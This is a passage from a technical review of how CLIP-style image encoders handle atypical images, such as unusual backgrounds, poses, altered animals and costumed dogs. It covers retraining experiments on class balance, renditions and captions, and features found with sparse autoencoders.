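Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the drop remains without the background. They cut out each animal, placed it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the difference between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of the difference has other causes, such as the animal's pose or visibility. Removing the background may not explain all of the 6.5-point reduction either, because cropping also makes small animals larger. The method also used the correct answer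 to decide which cut-out to classify, so these figures help diagnose the problem but don't measure what the encoder could do unaided.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They hid groups of similar patches from the encoder, measured how far the similarity to the chosen label fell, and checked whether the important patches lay on the animal or behind it. A CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, or 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

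This probably understates the role of the background. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The important patches lie on the bear, so the method counts the error as a confusion between similar animals. But if the bear had been on snow, CLIP might have chosen "polar bear". The method detects backgrounds that support a wrong label, but it misses cases where a background that would have supported the right label is absent. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a background supporting the right label, in which CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a river bird, by relying on the water around it.

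Naming both the object and the background in captions is not enough to make an encoder separate them, at least when one nearly always predicts the other. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP encoders on pictures of nine kinds of object. Most pictures showed the object against a colour typical of its class, and the captions named both the object and the colour. When the researchers then switched the colours between classes, accuracy was below 2% for both encoders, compared with about 70% before fine-tuning.

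### Unusual viewpoints and poses

Agarwal and colleagues built a test set called COVAR to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then flipped, rotated, shrank or otherwise changed the edited images, which gave 396,000 pictures. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing, which could also have changed the object.

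The table shows the accuracy of four encoders, in per cent. Each of the other columns adds one change to the new backgrounds.

| Encoder | New background | Upside down | Rotated | New viewpoint | Different size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| LAION-2B CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 59.7 | 43.2 | 53.9 | 32.2 | 30.1 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels | 64.1 | 48.1 | 59.9 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
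| DFN-5B CLIP, ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels | 65.2 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 36.7 | 39.3 |

New viewpoints roughly halve accuracy, even for SigLIP 2. The share of errors caused by the background doesn't increase much, so the encoders seem to have trouble with the object itself. But shrinking the object roughly doubles that share for most encoders, to between about 30% and 50%, perhaps because they have less visual information about the object.

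Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, removed the background. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright or turned at odd angles, and had people and models choose between two names for each picture. People with unlimited time were right on 98.9% of the turned objects. SigLIP, an earlier version of SigLIP 2, scored 98.0% on upright objects and 84.0% on turned ones. Five networks trained without captions averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones. Guessing gives 50%, so a model that recognised 68% of the turned objects and guessed the rest would be expected to score 84.0%. By the same calculation, 67.1% corresponds to recognising 34%.

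The test was somewhat unfair to networks because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the turned views from those that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong, and offered its wrong answer as the alternative. Most models did worse on these views than on the other turned views, while people did equally well on both. Google's chatbot Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the turned objects, so even in 2024 they weren't difficult for every model. It isn't clear whether Gemini's training data, encoder or reasoning explains its score.

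SigLIP's lead over networks trained without captions fits the idea that short captions help an encoder give similar embeddings to all poses of an object. But SigLIP was also trained on different images, and this test can't separate the two explanations. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that more data is not an easy remedy, because researchers would have to collect a very large number of photographs of objects in odd poses, or a large library of good 3D models to render. Rotating flat photographs is much easier, but it doesn't show hidden parts of an object, such as the underside of a chair.

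### Altered bodies

Some of the largest failures involve animals with the wrong number of legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, then asked five chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs. The chatbots averaged 2.1% accuracy, although they had answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

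Across all the altered pictures, which also included logos, flags and board games, about 76% of answers gave the number or fact that would have been right for the familiar version. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. The setting apparently helps the chatbot recognise the familiar thing, as snow does with a polar bear, but here recognition leads to the wrong answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on altered ones. On the altered images, 84.5% of its answers matched the usual number, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 19.5% and 13.0%. The images were not specifically of animals. *CounterCount* (2026) similarly tests 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and also separates correct answers from those that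 repeat the usual count.

These results all come from whole chatbots, so the errors may not originate in the image encoder. Vo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of image encoders, and the classifiers identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. These encoders must have come from other models, because outsiders can't access the ones inside the five chatbots. The classifiers might also have picked up traces of the image editing. Still, the result suggests that information about the extra leg reaches the language model, which then answers from prior knowledge of the animal.

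*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) supports this explanation. Two small Qwen2.5-VL chatbots scored 0% on the altered animals but could count animal legs almost perfectly in pictures where no familiar answer would mislead them. After further training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, their scores on the altered animals rose to between 22% and 35%. Their scores on other altered objects improved much less. The training seems to have weakened the models' habit of giving an animal's usual leg count without making them generally better at noticing odd details.

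### What a label reveals about features

Zero-shot classification has no language model to overrule the encoder, but the label is still an indirect sign of what the encoder represents. Take the pumpkin terrier and two competing labels, with text embeddings ψ₁ for "terrier" and ψ₂ for "jack-o'-lantern". The encoder prefers "terrier" if

$$\phi(x)\cdot(\psi_1-\psi_2)>0$$

Only the part of the image embedding along the difference between the two text embeddings affects which label is chosen. If a feature for costumed dogs is perpendicular to that difference, it has no effect on the choice, however strongly the picture activates it.

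If an encoder correctly labels an object in a rare combination, the combination did not outweigh the evidence for that label. That evidence may come from the object itself, as in successful retrieval of new combinations, or from its surroundings, as with the water ouzel. If the encoder chooses a wrong label, the test shows only that this label matched the image better than the correct one did.

CounterAnimal, COVAR and Vo and colleagues' altered animals have no set of clothed animals, so they don't measure how well encoders recognize dogs in costumes. Even a high score on such images would not show that an encoder represents more than a dog and a costume. A more informative test would pair pictures of dogs wearing costumes with pictures of dogs beside empty costumes, with captions that differ only in "wearing" and "beside". An encoder that merely adds up a dog and a costume would score at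 chance, so to score higher it must represent something about how the two go together. That could still be a general feature for clothes on a body rather than one specific to dogs.

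## Experiments that change the training data and retrain

Retraining can separate a concept's rarity from other causes of poor recognition more easily than comparisons between existing encoders can. Researchers change one property of the data, train a new encoder, and compare it with one of the same design trained on the original data. Because training is expensive, most of these experiments used between half a million and 57 million pictures, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP. Nearly all measured accuracy, and only a few also examined embeddings or features.

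### Uneven class counts

An image classifier trained on many images of tigers and few of night snakes tends to mistake night snakes for something more common. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found less of this bias in 41 public CLIP models. How often an ImageNet class appeared in the captions was only weakly related to CLIP's accuracy on that class, and barely related to how often CLIP chose it. Many individual rare classes did well, but groups of rare classes still did worse on average, which is compatible with the upward trend that Udandarao and colleagues found.

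To find out why, they ran about 400 training experiments with the same convolutional image encoder and image processing. Many runs used ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered this text in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Because every photograph has both a class label and a text, a classifier and a CLIP model can train on the same pictures.

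In one set of runs, Wen and colleagues replaced each text with a template such as "a photo of a tiger", which gave CLIP no more information than the classifier had. CLIP still favoured common classes less than the classifier did. The remaining difference was how many classes each model compared a picture with. The classifier used all 1,000 at every step, while CLIP used only those in its batch, about 600 in a batch of 1,024. When the researchers made the classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias fell to about the level of the template-trained CLIP. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. They suggest, as an intuition, that a picture of a rare class then has few common classes to compete with, so training can focus on recognising it.

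The same change also helps DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. DINO learns by making its outputs for different crops of a picture agree, and it describes each output by comparing it with a large set of learned reference vectors. Wen and colleagues trained DINO on 3.26 million LAION pictures and then fitted linear classifiers for 12 other datasets. Using a random quarter of the 65,536 reference vectors at each training step raised the average score from 56.7 to 60.0, close to the 60.8 of a DINO trained on ImageNet, which is much more even. CLIP's tolerance of uneven data therefore comes partly from how contrastive training sets up its comparisons, and not entirely from language.

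Uneven class proportions in the training data still bias the model. Wen and colleagues trained models on two samples of about 450,000 LAION pictures, one with LAION's own class proportions and one with the more even proportions of ImageNet-Captions. The model trained on the first sample was more biased. More data, more varied pictures within each class and more informative captions all reduced the bias.

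They also looked at the captions of YFCC-15M, a dataset of Flickr photographs, where 29 ImageNet classes occur fewer than 10 times. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes.

| Matching captions | Accuracy of each class (%) |
|---|---|
| 6–9 | 98, 46, 44, 34 |
| 5 | 48, 44, 42, 14, 10 |
| 4 | 90, 62, 52, 50 |
| 3 | 100, 94, 88 |
| 2 | 74, 50, 22, 16, 12 |
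| 1 | 82, 72, 44, 22, 6, 0 |
| 0 | 48, 20 |

Accuracy on the 29 classes averages 48%. Fang and colleagues report an average of 37.9% over all 1,000 classes for a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, so these rare classes are apparently no harder than the rest. Some of them probably have more relevant captions than the count suggests. The model scored 72% on potter's wheels, which have a single matching caption, but people may well have described other pictures of them with words like "pottery". The two classes with no matches are dog breeds, the kuvasz and the Dandie Dinmont terrier. The word "terrier" may have helped with the second, but it is hard to see how an encoder could connect "kuvasz" with a large white dog 48% of the time if the word never appeared with a picture of one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some captions.

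Wen and colleagues ran a stricter test, cutting the rarest classes in ImageNet-Captions to one picture each, or to none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on these classes. A version that kept OpenAI's finished text encoder and trained only the image encoder did far better, even on classes with no pictures. That text encoder had already learned about these classes from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. Its vector for a missing class presumably lay near those of similar classes, which would have let the new image encoder place unfamiliar pictures in roughly the right area. The result concerns only accuracy.

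MetaCLIP evens out its training data by capping how many pairs each entry on its word list can contribute. Wen and colleagues found that this makes the most common ImageNet classes less dominant than in LAION, but the distribution remains very uneven. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes such capping as one step of a procedure that adjusts a table until its totals match a target. It also shows that CLIP's loss applies a similar step to each batch. MetaCLIP 2 extends the capping to captions in other languages.

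Liang and colleagues balanced training data by appearance, and Ghosh and colleagues by labelled concept. Data can also be balanced by feature. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, fitted an SAE to CLIP's embeddings of a labelled dataset and used it to choose training pictures. Early in training they favoured pictures that activate common features, and later those that activate rare ones. This more than doubled the speed of training without lowering accuracy. However, the models they trained were ordinary classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how this selection would affect a vision-language encoder's own features.

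### Training without drawings

OpenAI's CLIP surprised researchers by coping well with sketches, paintings and odd photographs that defeated earlier classifiers. Fang and colleagues tested whether this came from its images, its captions or its loss. Better models tend to do better on every test, so they used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

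Here β is a curve, fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, that predicts accuracy on the new test from ImageNet accuracy. A model has positive effective robustness if its accuracy on the new test is higher than the curve predicts.

On ImageNet-Captions, CLIP models and classifiers followed roughly the same curve on most of the tests, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also removed most of the language from YFCC-15M by training an encoder on the images alone, then fine-tuning it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the altered tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar.

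They concluded that the variety of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. But this conclusion covers only the recognition of ImageNet classes. A model shown a dog in a costume is marked correct if it names the breed, so these tests can't show whether captions affect how an encoder represents the costume.

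Fang and colleagues did not identify which images mattered. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested one candidate, which it calls renditions: sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to find more renditions. At least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION-400M were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. By setting strict thresholds for the classifiers and discarding the many ambiguous pictures, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

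They then trained the same small CLIP model on four sets of 57 million image-text pairs. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on test sets from which they had also removed pictures of the wrong kind.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
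| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pairs, so adding photographs alone is unlikely to remove it. But the remaining 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far above chance, so the encoder had learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

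In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers removed LAION pictures that closely resembled the test images, and accuracy held up well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the remaining data still contained at least 11 million renditions. An encoder therefore benefits greatly from having seen other drawings, but doesn't need near-copies of the particular drawing it is tested on.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not keep the mix of objects constant, so removing renditions may also have removed some objects, such as dragons, which appear mostly in drawings. Photographs with fine texture counted as natural, so most photographs of costumed dogs and stuffed animals probably stayed in the training set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about either.

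### Combinations missing from the training data

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, looked for combinations that no CLIP model was likely to have seen. They paired the 1,000 ImageNet class names with 140 adjectives and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 pairs. People checked that each picture showed both the object and the attribute. The researchers then dropped every pair whose two words appeared in the same caption in four families of public training data, even if the adjective described something else. They also removed pictures with a close match in those data. About 23,000 combinations and 60,000 pictures remained.

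Models trained on LAION and DataComp did well at choosing the right combination. Models trained on an unfiltered web collection did worse than those trained on a filtered version with 7 billion fewer images. SigLIP models that were better on ImageNet were no better on the new combinations. This comparison used finished models with different data and designs, so it can't show which difference mattered. Outsiders also couldn't check whether OpenAI's or Google's private data contained the combinations.

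Abbasi and colleagues also measured how well each model separated attributes from objects in its embeddings. Models that separated them better were more accurate on new combinations, and the separation was stronger in the text embeddings than in the image embeddings. The researchers suggest that text, which comes in separate words, passes this structure on to the image encoder through contrastive training. The evidence for this is correlational, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out. That paper argues that an encoder can handle unseen combinations reliably only if each embedding is a sum of one component per concept, with the components perpendicular to each other. It found that the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly had this structure.

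Withholding combinations from training is a more direct test. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and several other encoders on artificial objects in which each shape came in only two colours, then tested them on new pairings. Encoders did better if the experimenters could change the internal representation of colour or shape without changing the other. However, colour and shape are far simpler than the concepts in web photographs, and fine-tuning shows more about what an encoder had already learned than about how web data shaped it.

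In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP from scratch on data that left out certain combinations of object and style. For example, the data might include photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. They kept the model type, training procedure and class balance constant, and the dataset size comparable. The table gives accuracy on sketches of the withheld classes, with ImageNet-Captions as the main source of photographs.

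| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1 |
| Other styles, sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9 |
| Other styles, sketches of all classes in the test | 44.3 |

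Clip art, paintings and other styles helped the encoder recognise sketches even when it had never seen one. But sketches of the wrong classes could be useless or slightly harmful. If all the sketches in training show cats or cars, the encoder can learn to associate the sketch style with those labels, and it will then tend to give them to a sketch of a dog. Sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

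Similarly, an encoder whose training images showed costumes only on dogs might treat a costume as evidence of a dog and mislabel a cat in a pumpkin suit. An overlap between the costume and dog directions, like the one that could explain Qu and Xie's results, would be enough to cause this error without a compound feature.

Training on sketches of the withheld classes themselves added another 7.4 points over the best alternative, so combining a known object with a known style did not work quite as well as training on the two together. Part of that gap may arise because the sketches in the last row came from the same collection as the test pictures, while those in the row above came from a different one.

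### Changing or removing the text

Fang and colleagues changed the captions used to train an encoder while keeping the images the same. They used ImageNet-Captions, in which about 99% of the photographs have a title.

| Text paired with each photograph | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Title | 26.2 |
| Title and description | 27.8 |
| Title, description and tags | 31.5 |
| Template naming the class, then title, tags and description | 34.7 |
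| Template naming the class, nothing else | 50.5 |

A classifier trained on the class labels of the same photographs reached 48.7%. Adding more human-written text to the captions helped, probably because it made them more likely to name the object. The title alone names the class in 52% of cases, and the title, description and tags together name it in 94%. When a template already named the class, adding anything else to the caption lowered the score.

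That last comparison shows that ImageNet accuracy can be a misleading measure of what an encoder represents. If every terrier is captioned "a photo of a terrier", contrastive training does not reward the encoder for distinguishing a terrier in a costume from one without, yet ImageNet accuracy is 19 points higher than with the real captions. Wen and colleagues measured the representation itself in similar experiments and found that more descriptive captions preserved more variation among the embeddings of pictures from the same class. This variation could include differences such as a costume, but they did not check what it consisted of.

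*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with encoders trained on images alone. Captions improved performance on new classification tasks if the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent in wording. Otherwise, adding captions could make the encoder worse. This result is compatible with that of Fang and colleagues, who studied robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy rather than accuracy itself.

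Others have tried to improve the captions. In *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023), Fan, Krishnan and colleagues used a language model to reword each caption in several ways, then trained CLIP on a random mixture of the original and reworded versions. ImageNet accuracy rose by 8.2 points with CC-12M and by 2.4 points with LAION-400M. The language model received only the captions, not the pictures, so it could vary the wording but could not add details, such as a costume, that the original caption left out.

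A model that takes the image as input can add such details. Li, Tu and colleagues used one to write new captions for about 1.3 billion web images in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), and CLIP models trained on these captions became better at matching images and captions. Both papers report mainly how well the encoders perform on tasks, so neither shows whether new captions create new features.

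To compare training with and without text, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, which uses captions, and DINO, which uses only images, on the same 10 million DataComp images. Both used the same Vision Transformer and the same number of passes through the data. Linear classifiers on the two embeddings did about equally well on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP, 66.4% for DINO). CLIP was far better at car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and better at bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), but slightly worse at flowers (78.7% against 80.7%). Training on names like those of car models may lead an encoder to represent small visual differences that it could otherwise leave out.

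To compare the representations themselves, the researchers searched the training images for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same printed text, even when their style or setting differed, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours and visual style. DINO was also less affected by changes in orientation. When they built chatbots on the two encoders, the one with CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text in pictures, as one would expect if captions often copy that text.

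This is one of the few results here about what an encoder represents, and it suggests that captions push an encoder towards representing what people name. If captions call both a plush terrier and a live one "terrier", CLIP would then represent the two as more alike than DINO would. But the researchers chose the pairs on which the encoders disagreed most, which exaggerates the difference, and they compared whole embeddings instead of individual features. DINO and CLIP also have different losses, so captions are not the only difference between them.

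### Removing something and looking inside

None of these experiments removed just one atypical concept, such as the costumed dog, from the training data and then checked whether the retrained encoder had a feature for it. Kempf and colleagues come closest, because they withheld particular combinations and also examined the encoders with SAEs.

For this analysis, Kempf and colleagues used models trained mainly on CC-12M, since SAEs had extracted only poor features from the models trained on ImageNet-Captions. For each class, they listed the most important SAE features in one style and counted how many were also on the list for another style. An encoder trained on a variety of styles shared more features between styles than one trained almost entirely on photographs. The overlap was about 7 percentage points higher for clip art and about 4 points higher for sketches, so changing the training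 data changed which features the encoder used for the same pictures. They measured only the overlap, and did not look for a feature specific to sketched dogs or check whether one appeared when sketched dogs were added to the training data.

In an experiment on Quick, Draw! pictures, crude doodles from an online drawing game, they also removed words from captions while keeping the pictures. In the original training set, half of the captions for pictures in such styles named the style, and half used a neutral phrase such as "an image of a dog". The encoder recognised doodles with 50.7% accuracy for classes whose doodles it had seen in training, but with 1.7% accuracy for classes whose doodles had been withheld. Its embeddings of doodles lay well apart from those of other pictures.

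Kempf and colleagues suspected that style words in the captions caused the encoder to separate doodles from other pictures, so they retrained with neutral captions only. The doodles' embeddings then lay among those of the other pictures. This supports the theoretical prediction that an encoder keeps a distinction in its embedding when captions express it, and the evidence comes from changing the captions directly. But it is a single case, about a whole style that looks very different from everything else.

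Accuracy fell to 0.7% on withheld classes and to 46.2% on the others. The doodles were still separate in the intermediate layers, where their representations were less similar to those of other styles and the encoder used fewer of the same neurons to recognise a given class in both. Removing words from the captions had removed a distinction from the final embedding but not from the computation that leads to it. An SAE fitted to an earlier layer could therefore find a feature for something that the captions never mention.

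The doodle results also suggest that compound features might form when a class looks very different in one style than in others. An encoder that recognises a doodled cat but not a doodled dog, despite having learned to recognise dogs in photographs and other drawings, may have learned something specific to each doodled class. That would resemble a set of compound features, although Kempf and colleagues did not isolate any. A doodled dog looks so unlike a photographed one that a dog direction learned from other images may barely respond to it. A separate feature is less necessary for a terrier in a pumpkin costume, which still has a terrier's face.

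## Features found in trained encoders

Researchers can also look for features inside a trained encoder. In CLIP, they have found features for unusual concepts, including taxidermy and animals eating other animals. It is harder to tell how the training data shaped these features, because the images used to search for them also affect which ones are found.

### Neurons in the first CLIP models

Researchers first inspected single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of four early CLIP image encoders. For each neuron, they examined the pictures and the images of English words that activated it most, along with synthetic pictures optimised to activate it. Many neurons were "multimodal", meaning they responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and printed words. A Spider-Man neuron, for example,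 responded to the hero in costume, to comics, to spiders and to the word "spider".

In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% had a clear meaning, 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers couldn't interpret the other 6%. One neuron detected bunny ears, and others detected duplicates of the same person or thing. The bunny-ears neuron comes closest to detecting dressed-up animals, though it might respond to the ears on any person or animal, including real rabbits.

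Which famous people had their own neuron varied from model to model. Goh and colleagues had the impression that this depended on how often a person appeared in the dataset and how strongly people reacted to them. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. Places fitted this pattern less well. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to be part of a Europe neuron instead. This may be because Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no equally natural group to join. If so, a concept's chance of having its own neuron depends on the concepts related to it as well as its frequency.

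CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. OpenAI reported a similar case in its 2021 announcement of the work, in which CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction, which an SAE can search for, or in some more complicated structure.

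### From recorded activations to a named feature

The procedure of Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, is typical. They ran ImageNet's pictures through a CLIP ViT-B/16 and recorded the activations of randomly chosen patches at layer 11 of 12. They subtracted the mean from each activation vector, rescaled it to length one, and fitted a dictionary of 24,576 directions, or 32 for each of the vector's 768 numbers. The SAE computes the feature activations as

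$$f(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x̂** is the vector rebuilt from the active features, and λ is the weight of the penalty on feature activity. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

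Researchers then rank pictures by how strongly they activate each feature and name the feature from those at the top. A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually ask a language model what the top pictures have in common, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes. The prompt in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contains a grid of nine pictures, their activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, and a request for a one-sentence summary. The example answer is "white and brown dogs".

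If a feature is active on 1% of half a million pictures, the top nine are less than 0.2% of the 5,000 that activate it. The last step is therefore to check pictures further down the ranking, where the content can change. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures that activated an East Africa neuron to different degrees. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which were much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity.

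*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) similarly checked SAE features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the features were less specific when they activated more weakly. A Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other bridges and tourist sights. For a suspected costumed-dog feature, the pictures that activate it less strongly would be the most informative. If dogs without costumes and empty costumes both activate it at about half strength, it may be only the direction halfway between "dog" and "costume".

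A label can also fit every picture and still misdescribe what the feature detects. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. To tell such cases apart, they cropped each of a feature's top pictures twice, shifted the second crop by one patch, and measured how far the activation moved within the area both crops shared. In three CLIP encoders, the largest group of features had activations that stayed in place, which suggests that these features respond to local detail. Other features had activations that moved a lot, and these seem to depend on the whole picture. A feature that responds only to orange felt could easily be labelled "dogs in pumpkin costumes" if its top pictures showed dogs wearing it.

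The usual measures of an SAE's quality don't catch such mistakes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that these measures don't directly test whether features match meaningful concepts. Still, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that SAE features mix meanings much less than CLIP's own neurons do.

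### Taxidermy, predators and a penguin in a scarf

Some of the best-known unusual features come from an SAE with 65,536 directions, which a researcher trained in 2024 on activations from OpenAI's large CLIP as it processed ImageNet pictures. The activations came from the class token, a vector that gathers information about the whole picture, at a late layer. The researcher named each feature after looking at the 16 pictures that activated it most. The names included taxidermy, museum exhibits, animals eating other animals, mothers with young, repeated identical animals or people, and the First World War.

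ImageNet has no categories for these things, and the SAE was trained without labels or captions, so the encoder's activations must already have distinguished such pictures in some way. Captions could explain why, since someone who posts a picture of a stuffed fox has good reason to write "taxidermy" or "museum". However, pictures of stuffed animals also tend to look different from pictures of live ones, with glass cases and plain backdrops, so an encoder might separate them even without captions. Nobody has checked this feature against caption counts.

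The feature for animals eating other animals is more interesting because it seems to involve a relation between two things. But the pictures that activate it most strongly can't show whether it responds to eating, to any two animals close together, or to something simpler such as blood. One test would be to compare it with the feature for mothers with young, using pictures of a lioness carrying prey and a lioness carrying a cub. Both pictures show a large animal with a smaller one in its mouth, so if each feature responded only to the picture that matches it, the features would have to represent more than the presence of two animals.

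The same dictionary includes one documented case of a dressed animal. One of the pictures that most activated a feature for *Doctor Who*, a British television series, showed a penguin wearing the scarf that Tom Baker wore in the title role. The feature apparently responded to the scarf as a reference to the series, since the other top pictures did not all show animals in clothes. An encoder with separate features for animals and clothing would behave this way, although the picture may also have activated a compound feature.

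Another SAE from 2024 decomposes the final embeddings of a large LAION-trained CLIP into 163,840 directions. Only about 58,000 of them, or 35%, were active for any of the 1.4 million ImageNet pictures used to fit it. Many of the strongest directions represented image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light, while others represented dog breeds, times of day, emotions and groups of people. A language model wrote the labels, and a human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. Searching such a library for "costume" could therefore easily miss a relevant feature or find a wrongly named one.

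Qin and colleagues later found that this SAE had more than 10,000 active features per image, counting even very weak activations. The embedding has only 1,280 numbers, so the decomposition is far from sparse. An image's top-ranked feature may account for only a small part of its embedding.

### Dressed and posed animals in published examples

Several papers describe features for dogs in particular situations. *DB-KSVD* (2025) uses a different method of fitting a dictionary to embeddings and represents each picture with 32 features. For a photograph of a cocker spaniel, the strongest feature was labelled "Chocolate Labrador Retrievers". The rest of the top five included "relaxed dogs in comfortable, affectionate settings", "a group of dogs together" and a feature for Scottish terriers. Either the features are broader than their labels, or the method combines features for several breeds to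 approximate a breed that has no feature of its own. A picture of a honeycomb most strongly activated "whimsical or unconventional objects in everyday settings", a label that could apply to almost any odd image.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a feature for dogs with their tongues out. The feature is weak evidence about contrastive encoders because it comes from layer 5 of the chatbot Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has its own training data.

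Two other examples look more like separate features adding up. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), a film monster with a wolf's head activated a wolf feature, and a pig-like cartoon character activated a pig feature. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes CLIP embeddings as sums of word concepts, and it broke pictures of Dalmatians down into concepts for dogs and for black and white spots. This method can't find a compound feature that has no word in its list, so it is likely to make embeddings look more additive than a sparse autoencoder would.

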